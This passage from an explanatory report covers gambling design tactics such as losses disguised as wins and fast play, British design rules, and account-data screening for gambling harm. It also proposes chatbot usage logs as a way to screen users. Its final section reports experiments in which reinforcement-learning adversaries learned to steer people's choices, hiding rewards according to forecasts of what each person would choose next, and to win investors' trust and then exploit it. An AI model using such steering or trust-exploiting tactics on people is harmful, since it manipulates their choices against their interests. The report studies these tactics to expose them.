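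Scarfe and colleagues tested negative sounds again with 73 students, who each played 200 spins with the usual sounds and 200 with negative ones. Each game had 27 real wins and 39 disguised losses. Students who began with the usual sounds estimated 50 wins in the game with those sounds and 38 in the game with negative sounds. Those who began with the negative sounds showed no real difference, estimating 46 wins with the negative sounds and 44 with the usual ones. A second experiment with 70 students, in which only the disguised losses had a negative sound, found the same pattern. Negative sounds may therefore help mainly when players can compare them with the usual ones.

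### Why the gap is a useful sign

The difference between the wins people remember and the wins they had is one of the more practical user-side signs of exploitation. An evaluator can measure it by asking users a single question and comparing their answers with a log of results, without judging how they should spend their time.

The gap also matters to whether people would endorse their play on reflection. A student in Scarfe's first experiment who remembered 50 wins believed that she had won one spin in four, when she had really won about one in seven. If she says she is happy with the game, her judgment rests on a mistaken belief about how often she won.

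The gap can be traced to the machine. Jensen varied only the number of disguised losses, keeping real wins the same across games, and people's estimates changed. This is much stronger evidence than a comparison between heavy and light gamblers.

However, some overestimation probably has nothing to do with exploitation. Few people can count their wins accurately over 200 spins. In Scarfe's first experiment, estimates for the usual game varied so much that their standard deviation was 33 wins, more than the true number of wins. An evaluator therefore needs a comparison version of the product. In the experiment with 1-cent and 20-cent spins, people overestimated their wins on the multiline game but not on the one-line game, so poor counting alone can't explain the error.

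A gap also doesn't prove that the mistake makes people play more. *Cue the sad trombone* (Myles, Bennett and Newall, 2026) cites an experiment in which a short explanatory video about disguised losses prevented the overestimates. If players who have seen the video play just as much, the false belief wasn't what kept them playing. The celebrations could still act as rewards for someone who knows they lost money.

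### Do disguised losses prolong play?

The evidence on losses presented as wins is better than the evidence on near-misses, but still incomplete. In one experiment that Scarfe and colleagues describe, gamblers played 100 spins with few, a moderate number or many of these losses, and could then continue as long as they liked. High-risk gamblers continued for significantly longer with the moderate number than with few or many. The researchers suggest that a moderate number breaks up losing runs without players noticing the trick. This is plausible, but the best-known near-miss experiment also found the strongest effect at a moderate number, and later studies didn't reliably reproduce it.

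Leino and colleagues found similar evidence in records from real gambling machines, where players were more likely to continue after a disguised loss than after an ordinary one. However, a disguised loss returns some of the stake, so players have more credits left to continue with. Players who bet on many lines also see more disguised losses, and they may be keener gamblers to begin with.

In *Losses Disguised as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots*, Graydon, Stange and Dixon (2018) offered 33 students four games on one screen. Two paid back 115% of stakes and two paid back 85%, and one game in each pair had disguised losses. The students divided 100 spins among the games as they wished, then chose one game to continue with. Of the students, 58% chose the winning game with disguised losses and 24% chose the winning game without them. Another 15% chose the losing game with disguised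 losses, and 3% chose the losing game without them.

Most students evidently liked disguised losses when they were winning overall. But every game had 19 real wins, so the researchers kept the payback equal by making the wins larger in the games without disguised losses. The students may simply have preferred frequent small payouts to rarer large ones, whether or not the small ones were losses.

### Faster games

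Faster play amplifies a game's other effects. On a slot that keeps 5% of stakes on average, a player who bets £1 every 2.5 seconds makes 1,440 spins an hour and loses an average of £72. At one spin every 5 seconds, the average loss halves to £36. The faster player also experiences twice as many rewards and disappointments to learn from in that hour.

Slower games cut losses only if players don't stay longer or bet more to make up for it. *The Impact of Speed of Play in Gambling* (Harris and Griffiths, 2017) reviewed 11 studies, nine of them experiments. Gamblers generally preferred faster games and found them more exciting. Speed had less consistent effects on how they gambled.

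In the largest experiment in the review, Sharpe and colleagues compared machines with 3.5 and 5 seconds between bets, using 779 gamblers in gambling venues. They found no significant difference in time spent, number of bets or money lost. Delfabbro and colleagues compared the same two speeds in a laboratory with 24 gamblers. The faster game led to more bets but no significant change in spending.

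Ladouceur and Sévigny tested a much larger difference in speed, 5 seconds per round against 15, on 43 people. Those given the faster game played more rounds and underestimated how many they had played, but they didn't spend significantly more time or money.

Problem gamblers may be more sensitive to speed. Linnet and colleagues found that nine of 15 pathological gamblers, but only one of 15 others, kept playing a game with a 2-second interval until someone told them to stop. The pathological gamblers also played for longer than the others at 3 seconds, so much of the difference at 2 seconds could come from the gamblers themselves rather than the speed. Loba and colleagues linked faster play with difficulty in stopping in another experiment, but their fast game had sound and their slow game didn't, so the result can't be attributed to speed.

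Drastically slowing a game can reduce how much people gamble. In *A speed-of-play limit reduces gambling expenditure in an online roulette game*, Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues recruited 1,002 British adults who had played online roulette and gave each of them £4 to bet with. Some played at the commercial game's usual speed, and others were limited to one spin a minute. The limit reduced the total amount gambled because the drop in spins outweighed any increase in bet size.

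*Putting the Brakes on Slot Machine Gambling*, a University of Waterloo thesis, describes two experiments with a simulated slot machine that briefly locked before spins. In the first, people who faced these delays spent less time gambling once they were free to leave. Their reported enjoyment was not reliably lower.

Celebratory effects may speed up play. In the preregistered experiment *The Effects of Sensory Feedback on Simulated Online Slot Machine Gambling*, participants played 200 spins with either rich or reduced effects after wins. Those with richer effects started spins sooner, though they bet no more and reported much the same experience. A rule restricting sounds could therefore slow play slightly, in which case an evaluation that attributed the whole slowdown to a speed limit would overstate the limit's effect.

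### Self-control and "dark flow"

*The Relationship Between Gambling Event Frequency, Motor Response Inhibition, Arousal* examined a possible reason fast games are hard to stop playing. Fifty regular gamblers who had never had gambling problems played a simulated slot machine. Its spin button was usually green but sometimes turned red, which meant they should not press it.

| Time between spins | Successfully held back on red | Felt self-control (1–9) | Dissociation (5–25) |
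|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 65.8% | 6.78 | 6.48 |
| 3 seconds | 75.5% | 6.82 | 7.04 |
| 4.5 seconds | 86.7% | 6.96 | 9.76 |

Players were much worse at restraining themselves on the fast machine than on the slow one, but felt almost as much in control. This resembles the gap between remembered and actual wins, and it suggests that asking people whether they feel in control would miss the effect. However, briefly holding back a button press is very different from deciding to stop playing and go home.

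The scores in the dissociation column, which combine answers to questions about feeling in a trance and losing track of time, rose as the game slowed down. This result is more surprising, because many researchers expect fast play to produce this state. However, the scores were low at every speed, and the participants had to keep watching for red buttons, which makes a trance less likely.

The trance that Schüll's players called "the zone" is also known as dark flow. *Contrasting Mind-Wandering, (Dark) Flow, and Affect* (Kruger, Dixon and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a pleasurable but maladaptive state in which the game completely occupies the player. Disguised losses seem to promote dark flow by making the experience "smoother", according to *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* (Dixon, Stange and colleagues, 2017). Small payouts interrupt the long runs of spins without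 a payout that might otherwise break the player's absorption.

Scarfe's experiments offer some support. Students who moved from the usual sounds to negative ones reported less flow. Their average scores on a five-point scale fell from 2.49 to 2.22 in the first experiment and from 2.48 to 2.15 in the second. Students who played in the opposite order reported no significant change. In the first experiment, students who heard the negative sounds second also enjoyed the game less because of them, so they may have felt less absorbed because they liked the game less.

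In the Waterloo thesis, delays made people more aware of time passing but did not reliably reduce flow. If this holds up, designers could use delays to help players notice how long they have been playing without spoiling the game.

### The British rules

The Gambling Commission's rules on random outcomes, including the ban on adaptive games, protect the odds. RTS 14, a separate standard in the Commission's *Remote gambling and software technical standards (RTS)*, covers the design of the product around those odds. Its stated aim is to make products less likely to "exploit or encourage problem gambling behaviour".

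Rule 14A, which covers all online gambling, bars products from actively encouraging customers to chase losses, raise their stakes or continue after indicating that they want to stop. The guidance defines active encouragement as features or information that one could reasonably expect to make the behaviour more likely, so an operator can't defend a feature by saying that nobody intended that effect. One of its examples is offering a free game to someone who has chosen to leave. Some companion chatbots do something similar when users say goodbye. The rule still allows games such as blackjack, in which certain events let players increase their stakes.

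Rule 14B prevents customers from cancelling a withdrawal and gambling with the money instead. The Commission introduced this ban in May 2020.

Most of the remaining rules first applied to slots. Online operators had until 31 October 2021 to comply, according to *Evaluating the effectiveness of Responsible Game Design measures*, a commentary by the law firm Wiggin. The Commission extended the approach to other games on 17 January 2025. Babayemi sets out the changes in *Reminder*, a notice from the law firm Harris Hagan.

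| Rule | Requirement | Online slots | Other online casino games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14C | No features for playing several games at once | 2021 | 2025 |
| 14D | At least 2.5 seconds from one game's start to the next | 2021 | – |
| 14E | No turbo, quick-spin or slam-stop features | 2021 | 2025 |
| 14F | No celebration of returns at or below the stake | 2021 | 2025 |
| 14G | At least 5 seconds from one game's start to the next | – | 2025 |
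| 8A | No autoplay | 2021 | 2025 |

Poker between players is exempt from several of these rules. The Commission last updated RTS 14 in January 2026, adjusting only the wording of 14C.

Under speed rules 14D and 14G, players must release the button and press it again for each game, so holding it down can't start a series of games. Rule 14E stops players from shortening the wait for a result, which rules out stop buttons. This rule doesn't apply to bonus rounds that require no extra stake. Rule 8A bans autoplay, so players must commit to each game individually.

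The 2.5-second slot limit is mild compared with the experiments. It allows faster play than either of the speeds Sharpe and colleagues compared in real venues. The 5-second limit allows twelve roulette spins a minute, while Newall and colleagues allowed one.

A limit on stakes makes a speed limit more effective, because the two together cap how much a person can bet in an hour. Britain had no legal limit on online slot stakes until spring 2025, when it capped them at £5 a spin, and at £2 for players aged 18 to 24. At 2.5 seconds a spin, an older player can still stake as much as £7,200 an hour on one game, and a younger one £2,880.

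The 2025 changes also require casino games to display the time elapsed and the player's net position (total winnings minus total losses) since the session began. Skinner thought gamblers rarely see this running total. Displaying it corrects a player's belief about how much they have won or lost, but doesn't remove any reward that a jingle provides.

### How slots kept their celebrations

Rule 14F should have ended disguised losses on British online slots in 2021. Myles and colleagues tested this in February and March 2024 by playing 26 popular slots on a major British gambling site with their own money. They recorded 1,904 bets, of which 203 were real wins and 197 returned some money but less than the stake.

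Seventeen of the 26 games followed these partial returns with sounds they also used for wins. Some of these games played a shortened version of the winning sequence, such as its final chime, and in several the sounds for partial returns and wins were indistinguishable. Five games used clearly different sounds and three used none. The remaining game produced no partial returns in 200 bets.

Myles and colleagues then asked 400 British slot players whether recordings communicated a positive outcome. The recordings included sounds from outside gambling for comparison, such as the coin noise from *Super Mario Bros.* and a sad trombone. On average, the players heard 15 of the 19 partial-return sounds as positive.

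The problem is partly due to the Commission's guidance, which defines celebrating as using effects "associated with a win", so a game can play a cheerful sound after a loss as long as it never plays that sound after a win. The guidance also suggests a brief sound to indicate the result, so the silent games followed the rule's purpose more closely than its wording.

Myles and colleagues suggest either a library of independently tested neutral sounds or a ban on any sound after a partial return. They acknowledge that neither may be enough, since muting alone barely helped in the 2015 experiment. They also propose requiring the same negative sound after partial returns and complete losses, though Scarfe's results cast doubt on how much that would help players who have nothing to compare it with.

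### What the 2023 assessment found

The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* (2023) examined the slot rules that had taken effect by October 2021. Its main positive finding was that play had become less intense. Wiggin reports that the share of sessions lasting more than an hour fell from 7.8% to 6.9%, a relative drop of about 12%.

Players did not appear to compensate for the slower spins. The Commission found strong evidence that stakes had not risen in response, and reports of playing several slots at once fell significantly. It found no sizeable move to other gambling products, and no evidence that players had moved to unlicensed sites or that leisure gamblers enjoyed slots less. These results are useful because critics of design rules often predict that customers will bet more or go elsewhere.

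Reported binge gambling was stable, and players still considered slots easy to become engrossed in. Long sessions became slightly rarer, but people's ability to stay within the time they had intended to play did not change significantly. That result matters most for judging exploitation, since it is the closest measure of whether people played more than they wanted to. The Commission couldn't determine whether problem gambling had fallen, because the Health Survey for England had changed its method between 2018 and 2021.

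The data may have been too weak to show some benefits. Surveys asked about the previous 12 months, so in the later waves the Commission couldn't tell whether respondents were describing play before or after the changes. The surveys often had too few respondents to examine problem gamblers separately. Many players had never used stop buttons and already played more slowly than one spin every 2.5 seconds, so the speed rules changed little for them.

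The Commission also could not isolate the effect of any single rule. It introduced several at once and recognised from the outset that their effects would be hard to separate. It also introduced them during the pandemic, which had disrupted gambling both online and in venues. Some operators had already made similar changes voluntarily, so the "before" data included people playing partly reformed games. Some had also set their own maximum stakes, and operators were contacting more customers about safer gambling over the same period.

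The results for 14F are particularly hard to interpret. If many slots were still celebrating losses in 2022, as they were when Myles and colleagues played them in 2024, the assessment is weak evidence of what would happen if the celebrations stopped. If the Commission had randomly assigned different rules to different operators for the first few months, and checked that the games complied, it could have compared players' logs to learn which rules changed how people played.

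## Gambling account data used to find players being harmed

The British design rules apply equally to all customers. Online operators must also look for individual customers who are being harmed, and can do so by searching the bets and deposits they log against each named account. A marker of harm is a pattern in these records that predicts gambling problems, such as several deposits in one sitting.

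### What British operators must monitor

The Gambling Commission's *Remote customer interaction*, a licence condition for most online operators, requires monitoring from when an account opens and lists seven kinds of indicator. The examples below come from the Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2023).

| Required indicator | Examples |
|---|---|
| Customer spend | High spending compared with other customers, or for someone who is financially vulnerable |
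| Patterns of spend | Binges, growing deposits, large sums on payday |
| Time spent gambling | Lengthening sessions, play late at night |
| Gambling behaviour | Chasing losses, erratic betting, high stakes after a big win |
| Contact from the customer | Anger, complaints about not winning, requests for bonuses after losses |
| Use of gambling management tools | Repeated time-outs, earlier self-exclusion, limits set too high to matter |
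| Account indicators | Failed deposits, several payment methods, rarely withdrawing winnings |

Self-exclusion means asking an operator to bar you for a set period.

The operator's response must match the number and level of the indicators, and can go as far as closing the account. Once an operator finds "strong indicators of harm", it must stop marketing to the customer and block new bonuses. It must automate its response, but also review each case manually and let the customer contest the decision. However, each operator defines which indicators count as strong.

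*Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) describes a scoring system that five large operators agreed on through an industry body, the Senet Group. Each of nine markers scores from 0 to 3, and a total of 8 or more leads to some form of intervention. The markers include making 20 or more deposits in 28 days and depositing 2.5 times the player's six-month average in one day. When McAuliffe and colleagues applied the system to records from the betting site bwin, fewer than 1% of players reached the threshold on an average day.

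### Computing loss chasing from a log

Chasing losses means gambling more to win back what one has lost. The American diagnostic manual describes a gambler who "often returns another day to get even", but it doesn't specify how large the losses must be or how much the person must then bet. Auer and Griffiths (2022), in *An Empirical Attempt to Operationalize Chasing Losses in Gambling*, turned the idea into five formulas. Here is an invented week of play to try them on:

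| Evening | Deposits | Total staked | Winnings minus stakes | Left in account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | €40 | −€10 | €20 |
| Tuesday | 1 | €60 | −€40 | €0 |
| Wednesday | 3 | €150 | −€20 | €40 |
| Thursday | 0 | €80 | +€5 | €45 |
| Friday | 0 | €30 | −€10 | €35 |

The across-session formula pairs each session's result with the amount staked in the next session, here giving four pairs: −10 with 60, −40 with 150, −20 with 80, and +5 with 30. The worse the result, the more this player staked the following evening. The rank correlation, which compares the order of two lists on a scale from −1 to 1, is therefore −1, the value for the strongest possible chasing. The across-days formula does the same with daily totals, so it gives the same value for someone who plays once a day.

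The other three formulas are simpler:

- Within a session, the formula correlates the size of each bet with its place in the sequence. Bets of €1, €2, €4 and €8 would score +1.
- Account depletion is the share of sessions that end with less than €5 in the account. Only Tuesday qualifies, so the score is 20%.
- Frequent depositing is the share of sessions with more than one deposit. Only Wednesday qualifies, so this score is also 20%.

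Auer and Griffiths applied all five measures to a month of records from 16,771 online casino players and compared the results with risk ratings from mentor, a commercial tracking tool. Only frequent depositing clearly separated the groups. Low-risk players made more than one deposit in 5% of their sessions, medium-risk players in 13% and high-risk players in 18%. Account depletion was slightly more common among low-risk players, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The across-session correlations averaged just above zero in every group, so players tended to stake slightly less after a bigger loss.

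Frequent depositing may predict Mentor's rating well partly because the rating already includes the money a player spends and the number of failed deposits.

Chasing can also show in how soon a player comes back. Zhang, Rights and colleagues (2024), in *Between-session chasing of losses and wins in an online eCasino*, analysed 1.9 million sessions by 15,544 people on PlayNow, the gambling site owned by the province of British Columbia. Slot players took about 9% longer to return after losing one standard deviation more than their personal average, and returned about 7% sooner after winning one standard deviation more than usual. Only roulette players came back sooner after larger losses, by about 5%.

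The simple learning rule predicts that players will return sooner after a win, because a win raises the expected value of playing. But an earlier return may also just reflect money, since a player who has lost everything may have to wait for payday. *Winning and losing in online gambling* found behaviour within a session that is similarly hard to interpret. Players were more likely to continue after a win, and raised their stakes more, but they placed their next bet faster after a loss.

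These are averages, and players differed widely. In the PlayNow data, the result of the last session, the type of game and the timing together explained only 5% of the variation in how soon people returned. Accounting for differences between individuals raised this to 39%. A screen should therefore compare players with their own past behaviour as well as with other customers.

In *Investigating the impact of loss accumulation periods*, Edson, Tom and LaPlante (2026) studied 36,325 online sports bettors. Chasing a day's losses predicted self-exclusion better than chasing the latest loss, a week's losses or a month's losses.

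### Building a screening model

No single marker is reliable, so researchers combine many of them in a model. *Using machine learning to predict self-exclusion status in online gamblers* (Finkenwirth, MacDonald and colleagues, 2020) did this with a year of PlayNow data.

The researchers first summarized each player's bets as 20 input features, such as the number of days gambled, the average loss per session and how much the amount bet varied between sessions. The label, which the model learns to predict, was whether the player had a record of self-exclusion; 2,157 players did and 17,526 did not. The researchers then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. To validate it, they split the players into ten groups, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every group.

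The model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.75, meaning it would give a randomly chosen self-excluder a higher risk score than a randomly chosen other player 75% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. At the chosen cut-off, the model flagged 69% of self-excluders (about 1,490) and 35% of other players (about 6,130), so four out of five flagged players had no record of self-exclusion.

In a reduced model with six features, variation in the amount bet per session accounted for 32% of the predictive signal. This variation could reflect binges or loss chasing, but it could also come from a player who simply bets more after payday.

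The word "predict" in the paper's title is too strong, because some self-exclusions had expired before the year of data began. The model may partly have identified people who had already been barred and had returned.

### Two imperfect labels

Self-exclusion, in which gamblers ask to be barred, is a poor proxy for harm. Of 269 people evaluated in British Columbia's programme, 74% scored as problem gamblers, but only a small minority of problem gamblers ever enrol. *Using Machine-Learning Algorithms to Predict Self-Reported Problem Gambling* (Auer and Griffiths, 2026) cites a study of 7,732 self-excluders in which half of those who chose a six-month exclusion had opened their accounts less than a week earlier. A model trained to predict self-exclusion learns to treat harmed gamblers who never enrol as healthy players.

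The main alternative is the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), a nine-item questionnaire about the past year, including one item on whether the person has returned to try to win back lost money. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, and a total of 8 or more indicates problem gambling.

Questionnaires introduce their own errors. In Auer and Griffiths' 2022 study of self-reported problem gambling, 60 of the 1,287 casino players had the maximum score of 27, but only eight scored 26. Some of those 60 had probably clicked "almost always" for all nine questions without reading them. The researchers removed players who answered too quickly, leaving 945. Their model then had an AUC of 0.729.

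The problem gamblers in that study had bet less than half as much as the others over the previous month, an average of €3,253 against €7,032. Nearly half of them had taken a break from gambling during the month. On the days they gambled, they lost an average of €68, while the others won about €4 overall. A screen based on total monthly spending would have rated the problem gamblers as safer.

### Missed players and false alarms

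A model with a respectable AUC can still perform modestly in practice, as a 2026 study by Auer and Griffiths shows. They modelled 963 customers of a North American site, 168 of whom scored 8 or more on the PGSI. Their best model by AUC reached 0.789, but it missed 48% of the problem gamblers, and 77% of the players it flagged were not problem gamblers. These figures are rough because the test group had fewer than 200 people.

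Another of their models classified 83% of players correctly but found only 3% of the problem gamblers. A model that flagged nobody would have been about as accurate. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to judge a screen, and it is more useful to know how many harmed people it finds and how many of its alarms are false.

*Development and 30-Month Revalidation of a Machine Learning System* (Murch and Kairouz, 2023) reports better results from Quebec's public gambling site. In 2019, in a sample of 9,145 players, the system correctly identified 82% of those scoring 8 or more and 72% of the rest. In 2022, in a sample of 11,258, the figures were 82% and 74%. This stability is encouraging because models of human behaviour often get worse as the population changes. Auer and Griffiths suspect that the Quebec sample made the task easier because it included people who had bet only once in a year.

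Even this accuracy produces mostly false alarms when problem gambling is rare. Suppose an operator has 10,000 customers, of whom 300 are problem gamblers. A system with the 2022 figures would flag 246 of them and about 2,520 other people, so about one alarm in eleven would be correct. That error rate may be acceptable if an alarm triggers a message about spending, but not if it closes the account.

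Murch, French and Kairouz (2025), in *Online Gamblers' Preferences for Performance and Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, asked 107 Canadian online gamblers to judge hypothetical systems for detecting problem gambling. On average, the systems participants considered ready for use found about 74% of problem gamblers and correctly cleared about 69% of the others. Most published systems fell short of these levels. Participants also objected to systems that worked better for one age group than another, and few developers have checked for such differences. The task deliberately left out how common gambling problems are, so participants didn't see how many alarms would be false, and they might have been stricter if they had.

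Correctly flagging a player doesn't guarantee that they will get help that works. Finkenwirth and colleagues describe a study of PlayScan, a tool that told 779 Swedish online gamblers their risk level. Those at intermediate risk bet significantly less over the next 24 weeks, but those at the highest risk did not.

### Protection and targeting from the same data

Operators profit from the players they screen for harm. In the bwin records, players with the highest risk scores were much more likely to be among the top 1% by number of bets or money wagered. A list of the customers most at risk would therefore look a lot like a list of the biggest customers. The operator could use it to offer help or to decide who gets bonuses. *Unmasking Risky Habits* says the industry uses machine learning to support designs that draw people into longer and riskier betting.

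The British rule on marketing addresses this conflict, but an operator can weaken it by setting a high bar for "strong" indicators. In response, the Gambling Commission requires operators to check whether they contact at least as many customers as they would expect from problem gambling rates, and to be able to demonstrate that their approach works. It has enforced these duties, in one case finding that a licensee's only automatic controls to prevent harm in real time were financial backstops, and that the licensee had not evaluated its contacts with customers.

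Operators can point out that they developed the nine markers themselves. They can also reasonably object to false alarms, which would stop them advertising to customers who are not being harmed. Protecting players may also be good for business, since one study found that players who voluntarily set spending limits were more loyal, though those players might have been more loyal anyway.

Outsiders cannot rerun Finkenwirth and colleagues' study on the original records, because the British Columbia Lottery Corporation, which runs PlayNow, supplied the data under an agreement that forbids sharing it. The corporation also helps to fund the researchers' centre, but it had no say in the analysis.

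Spain wants to require gambling operators to use a standard method for detecting risky players. According to DLA Piper (2025), each licensed operator had been using its own criteria and thresholds when the regulator, the DGOJ, published a draft resolution for the standard method. SBC News' *DGOJ advances AI Gambling Risks Project on unclear timeline* (2025) reported that the method would use 60 variables describing behaviour and transactions. The regulator's head, Mikel Arana, has said that about 38 of 50 operators reported no risky players, which he found hard to believe.

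SoloAzar's *DGOJ Showcases AI-Based Risk Detection System at IGE 2026 in Rome* (2026) describes the Spanish regulator's presentation of the system at a trade conference in April 2026. The regulator trained the model on data from more than 500 people, and the model examines six months of each player's activity once a month. According to SoloAzar, Arana told an audience that all operators would have to use this common algorithm in 2026 because most had ignored their existing duties. None of these reports shows that its use has become compulsory.

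A shared algorithm would make operators comparable, but any mistake in it would affect the whole market. Five hundred people is a small training set compared with Quebec's 9,145. The six-month window may also be longer than necessary, since a University of Sydney research summary found that 30 days of account data worked about as well.

### Why a screen cannot identify the cause

An operator sees only its own customers' bets, while a bank can see payments to many gambling companies alongside the rest of a person's finances. Muggleton, Parpart and colleagues, in *The association between gambling and financial, social, and health outcomes*, used anonymous records of up to 6.5 million Lloyds Banking Group customers. People were about twice as likely to miss a mortgage payment the next month when gambling's share of their spending was 10 percentage points higher. Among 44-year-old women, five-year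 mortality was 69 in 10,000 for those who spent 30% of their annual outgoings on gambling and 50 in 10,000 for those who did not gamble.

Muggleton and colleagues state that this does not establish causation. Gambling may have caused the debts, or people with debts may have gambled hoping to pay them off. A third factor, such as illness or depression, could have led to both. Measuring gambling before the outcome helps only a little, because heavy gambling and the problems that accompany it can last for years.

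Screening models also can't show whether a site caused the harm they detect. Suppose a man starts playing slots at night after his wife dies, and a woman runs up debts on one site and then opens an account on another. A good screen would flag him at his site and her at the second site. Both flags would be correct, although neither of those two sites caused the original trouble.

A change to the product can also remove a marker without reducing harm. If an operator allowed only one deposit per session, frequent depositing would no longer appear in its records, but players might make larger deposits instead.

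At best, screening account data provides evidence that people are gambling more than they would endorse on reflection. Showing that the product's design is responsible requires an experiment that changes the product.

### The logs a chatbot company would need

A chatbot company could build a similar screen, and it already holds rough equivalents of most gambling markers:

| Gambling marker | Nearest chatbot record |
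|---|---|
| Long or late-night sessions | The time of every message |
| Growing deposits | Rising use compared with the person's own past, and purchases of extra messages |
| Self-exclusion and changed limits | Deleted accounts, cancelled subscriptions and raised time limits, with the date of any return |
| Distress in customer contact | Messages about wanting to stop, or about losing sleep or neglecting friends |
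| Wins and losses | Ratings, requests for a new answer, and whether the user got what they came for |

Wins and losses are the hardest part of gambling account data to reproduce for a chatbot. A casino records exactly how much a player won or lost in a session, but a chatbot has no equivalent record of whether a session went badly. Someone who asks for five new answers in a row may be chasing a better reply or sensibly fixing a bug. Without a good label for which users are being harmed, the screen would also flag a programmer who uses a chatbot all day because it helps her.

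The company would therefore need to ask users whether they use the chatbot more than they want to and, with their consent, link their answers to the logs. It should invite a random sample and follow up with those who don't reply. When researchers invited 100,000 bwin subscribers to take a gambling questionnaire, only 2% completed it, and those who did may not resemble the rest.

Conversations reveal far more about people than bets do, and a company could use a list of its most attached users to sell them subscriptions. It could reduce both risks by extracting only the counts it needs, deleting the linked text and keeping the scores from its marketing staff.

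The logs should also record which version of the model each person used, which notifications the company sent them and which product tests they were part of. Gambling screens usually leave out the operator's actions. With these records, researchers could check whether the number of flagged users rose after a particular update, and then test that update directly.

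## Algorithms trained to steer human choices in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can test causes that account data can only suggest. Researchers let an algorithm control the rewards, give it a target and measure how much people's choices change.

The main experiments use the same task. A person chooses between two buttons 100 times and earns a cent each time the chosen button pays. Before each choice, an algorithm decides whether the left button, the right button, both or neither will pay. One button is the target, and the algorithm's score is the share of presses on that button.

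An algorithm could score well by rewarding only presses of the target button, so the rules require it to place exactly 25 rewards on each button over the 100 trials. Someone with no preference would press the target half the time, and the best algorithms have raised that to about 70%.

### Training an adversary on a copy of human players

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built one of these algorithms, which they call an adversary, in three steps.

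Dezfouli and colleagues first built a stand-in for human players, because the adversary needed far more practice than people could provide. The stand-in was a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. After each trial, it updates that memory with which button the person pressed and whether it earned a reward, then gives a probability for each button on the next trial. The researchers fitted the network to the choices of 484 people who had done the task without an adversary. They found that ten memory cells worked best, which makes the network tiny by modern standards.

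They then froze the network and trained the adversary against it with reinforcement learning, which adjusts an algorithm's behaviour according to how its earlier actions scored. On each trial the adversary received the network's memory and predicted probabilities, the trial number and a count of the rewards already placed. It earned a point whenever the network pressed the target. Training maximized the total over all 100 trials, so the adversary could learn to give up a point early to gain several later.

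Finally, they ran the adversary on 157 new people recruited through the online labour platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. The network now followed each person's presses instead of making choices itself, which gave the adversary an up-to-date summary of what that person had experienced.

These people pressed the target 70% of the time. The rate had been somewhat higher against the network, at 76.4%, perhaps because the new participants differed from the people whose data had trained the network. The adversary learned by raising its score against a model fitted to human choices, without a theory of learning or information about which schedules work.

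### How to hide a reward

The adversary's main tactic works because participants see only the result of the button they press, not whether the other would have given a reward. A reward assigned to the unpressed button counts toward the compulsory 25, but the participant learns nothing from it.

Suppose the left button is the target, and on many trials a woman is 90% likely to press it. If all 25 of the right button's rewards fall on those trials, she will find an average of 2.5 of them. If the left button's 25 rewards fall on similar trials, she will find an average of 22.5. Both buttons have the same number of rewards, but she will find nine times as many on the left, so it is reasonable for her to conclude, wrongly, that the left button is rewarded more often.

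Dezfouli and colleagues studied the adversary's tactics by running it against the human-trained network. In one simulation, the adversary began by rewarding every press of the target button. Once the network was pressing the target reliably, the adversary assigned the other button's rewards to trials when the network would not collect them. It also began rewarding only some target presses, which saved rewards for later and barely changed the network's choices. When the network switched to the other button, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often until the network switched back.

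In another simulation, the network tended to alternate. After trying the other button and getting nothing, it usually returned to the target on the next trial. The adversary learned to put a reward on the other button for that next trial. A person with this habit would keep trying the other button one trial before it had a reward.

The adversary set its rewards using a forecast of the person's next choice, whereas a slot machine's odds don't depend on what the player is about to do. Finding that a system uses such forecasts to set rewards is a much more direct sign of exploitation than finding that its payouts are unpredictable.

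### Steering depends on the right model of the learner

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against simulated players that used Q-learning, which applies the simple learning rule to each button and favours the one with the higher expected value. The adversary used different tactics on these players and got them to press the target 73.4% of the time. In the first half of the task, it placed a few rewards on the target and let the players find none on the other button. Towards the end, it used up the other button's rewards while rewarding the target more often to cancel their effect.

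Most of the steering disappeared when the researchers tested each adversary on the other's learners. The adversary trained on human data moved Q-learners to only 55.2%, and the adversary trained on Q-learners moved the human-trained network to 58.1%. An auditor who tests a product on simulated users that learn too simply could therefore wrongly conclude that it barely steers anyone.

A model that predicts human choices well can still be a poor stand-in for people. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), an evaluation of a large model of human choice called Centaur, gives the example of a much simpler model that repeats the last choice with a fixed probability. In a task where the better option keeps switching, the simple model predicted people's next choices reasonably well but did not behave like a person when it played the task by itself. An adversary trained on such a stand-in could learn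 tricks that don't work on people, so the trial on 157 new people matters much more than the simulations.

### Lapses of attention and misplaced trust

Dezfouli and colleagues tried the same method on two other tasks. One was a test of restraint, similar to the slot machine whose spin button sometimes turned red. Over 350 trials, people had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one, which made up 10% of trials. The adversary could decide when the rare shapes appeared but could not add more of them, and it had no information about how the person was doing.

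The adversary moved more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people in the original data had made more errors. Putting them all there would probably have backfired, because people would have needed to stay alert for only a short stretch. The 139 people who faced the adversary averaged 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 for the 770 people who saw the shapes in random order. The researchers collected the two groups' data at different times and left out anyone with 32 or more errors. The effect is small and has more to do with attention than with reward learning.

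The trust game is closer to exploitation. In each of ten rounds, a human investor received 20 units and could send any amount to a trustee. The experimenters tripled whatever the investor sent, and the trustee decided how much to return. In data from 232 investors who received random repayments, people generally sent more after a round in which they got more back.

Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to play the trustee and earn as much as possible. It repaid generously in the early rounds, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. If an investor sent very little at the start, the adversary returned up to 75% of the tripled amount, which encouraged larger investments. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than a trustee making random repayments.

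A second adversary was trained to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. An investor who sends 10 of 20 units gives the trustee 30, and if the trustee returns 10, both end the round with 20. Sending fewer than 5 units always leaves a gap, because the investor keeps more than 15 and the trustee receives less than 15. Like the profit-maximizing adversary, this one repaid generously at first, which encouraged larger investments, but it then kept its repayments in proportion to what people sent. With 155 people, it produced a smaller gap than either random repayments or the profit-maximizing adversary.

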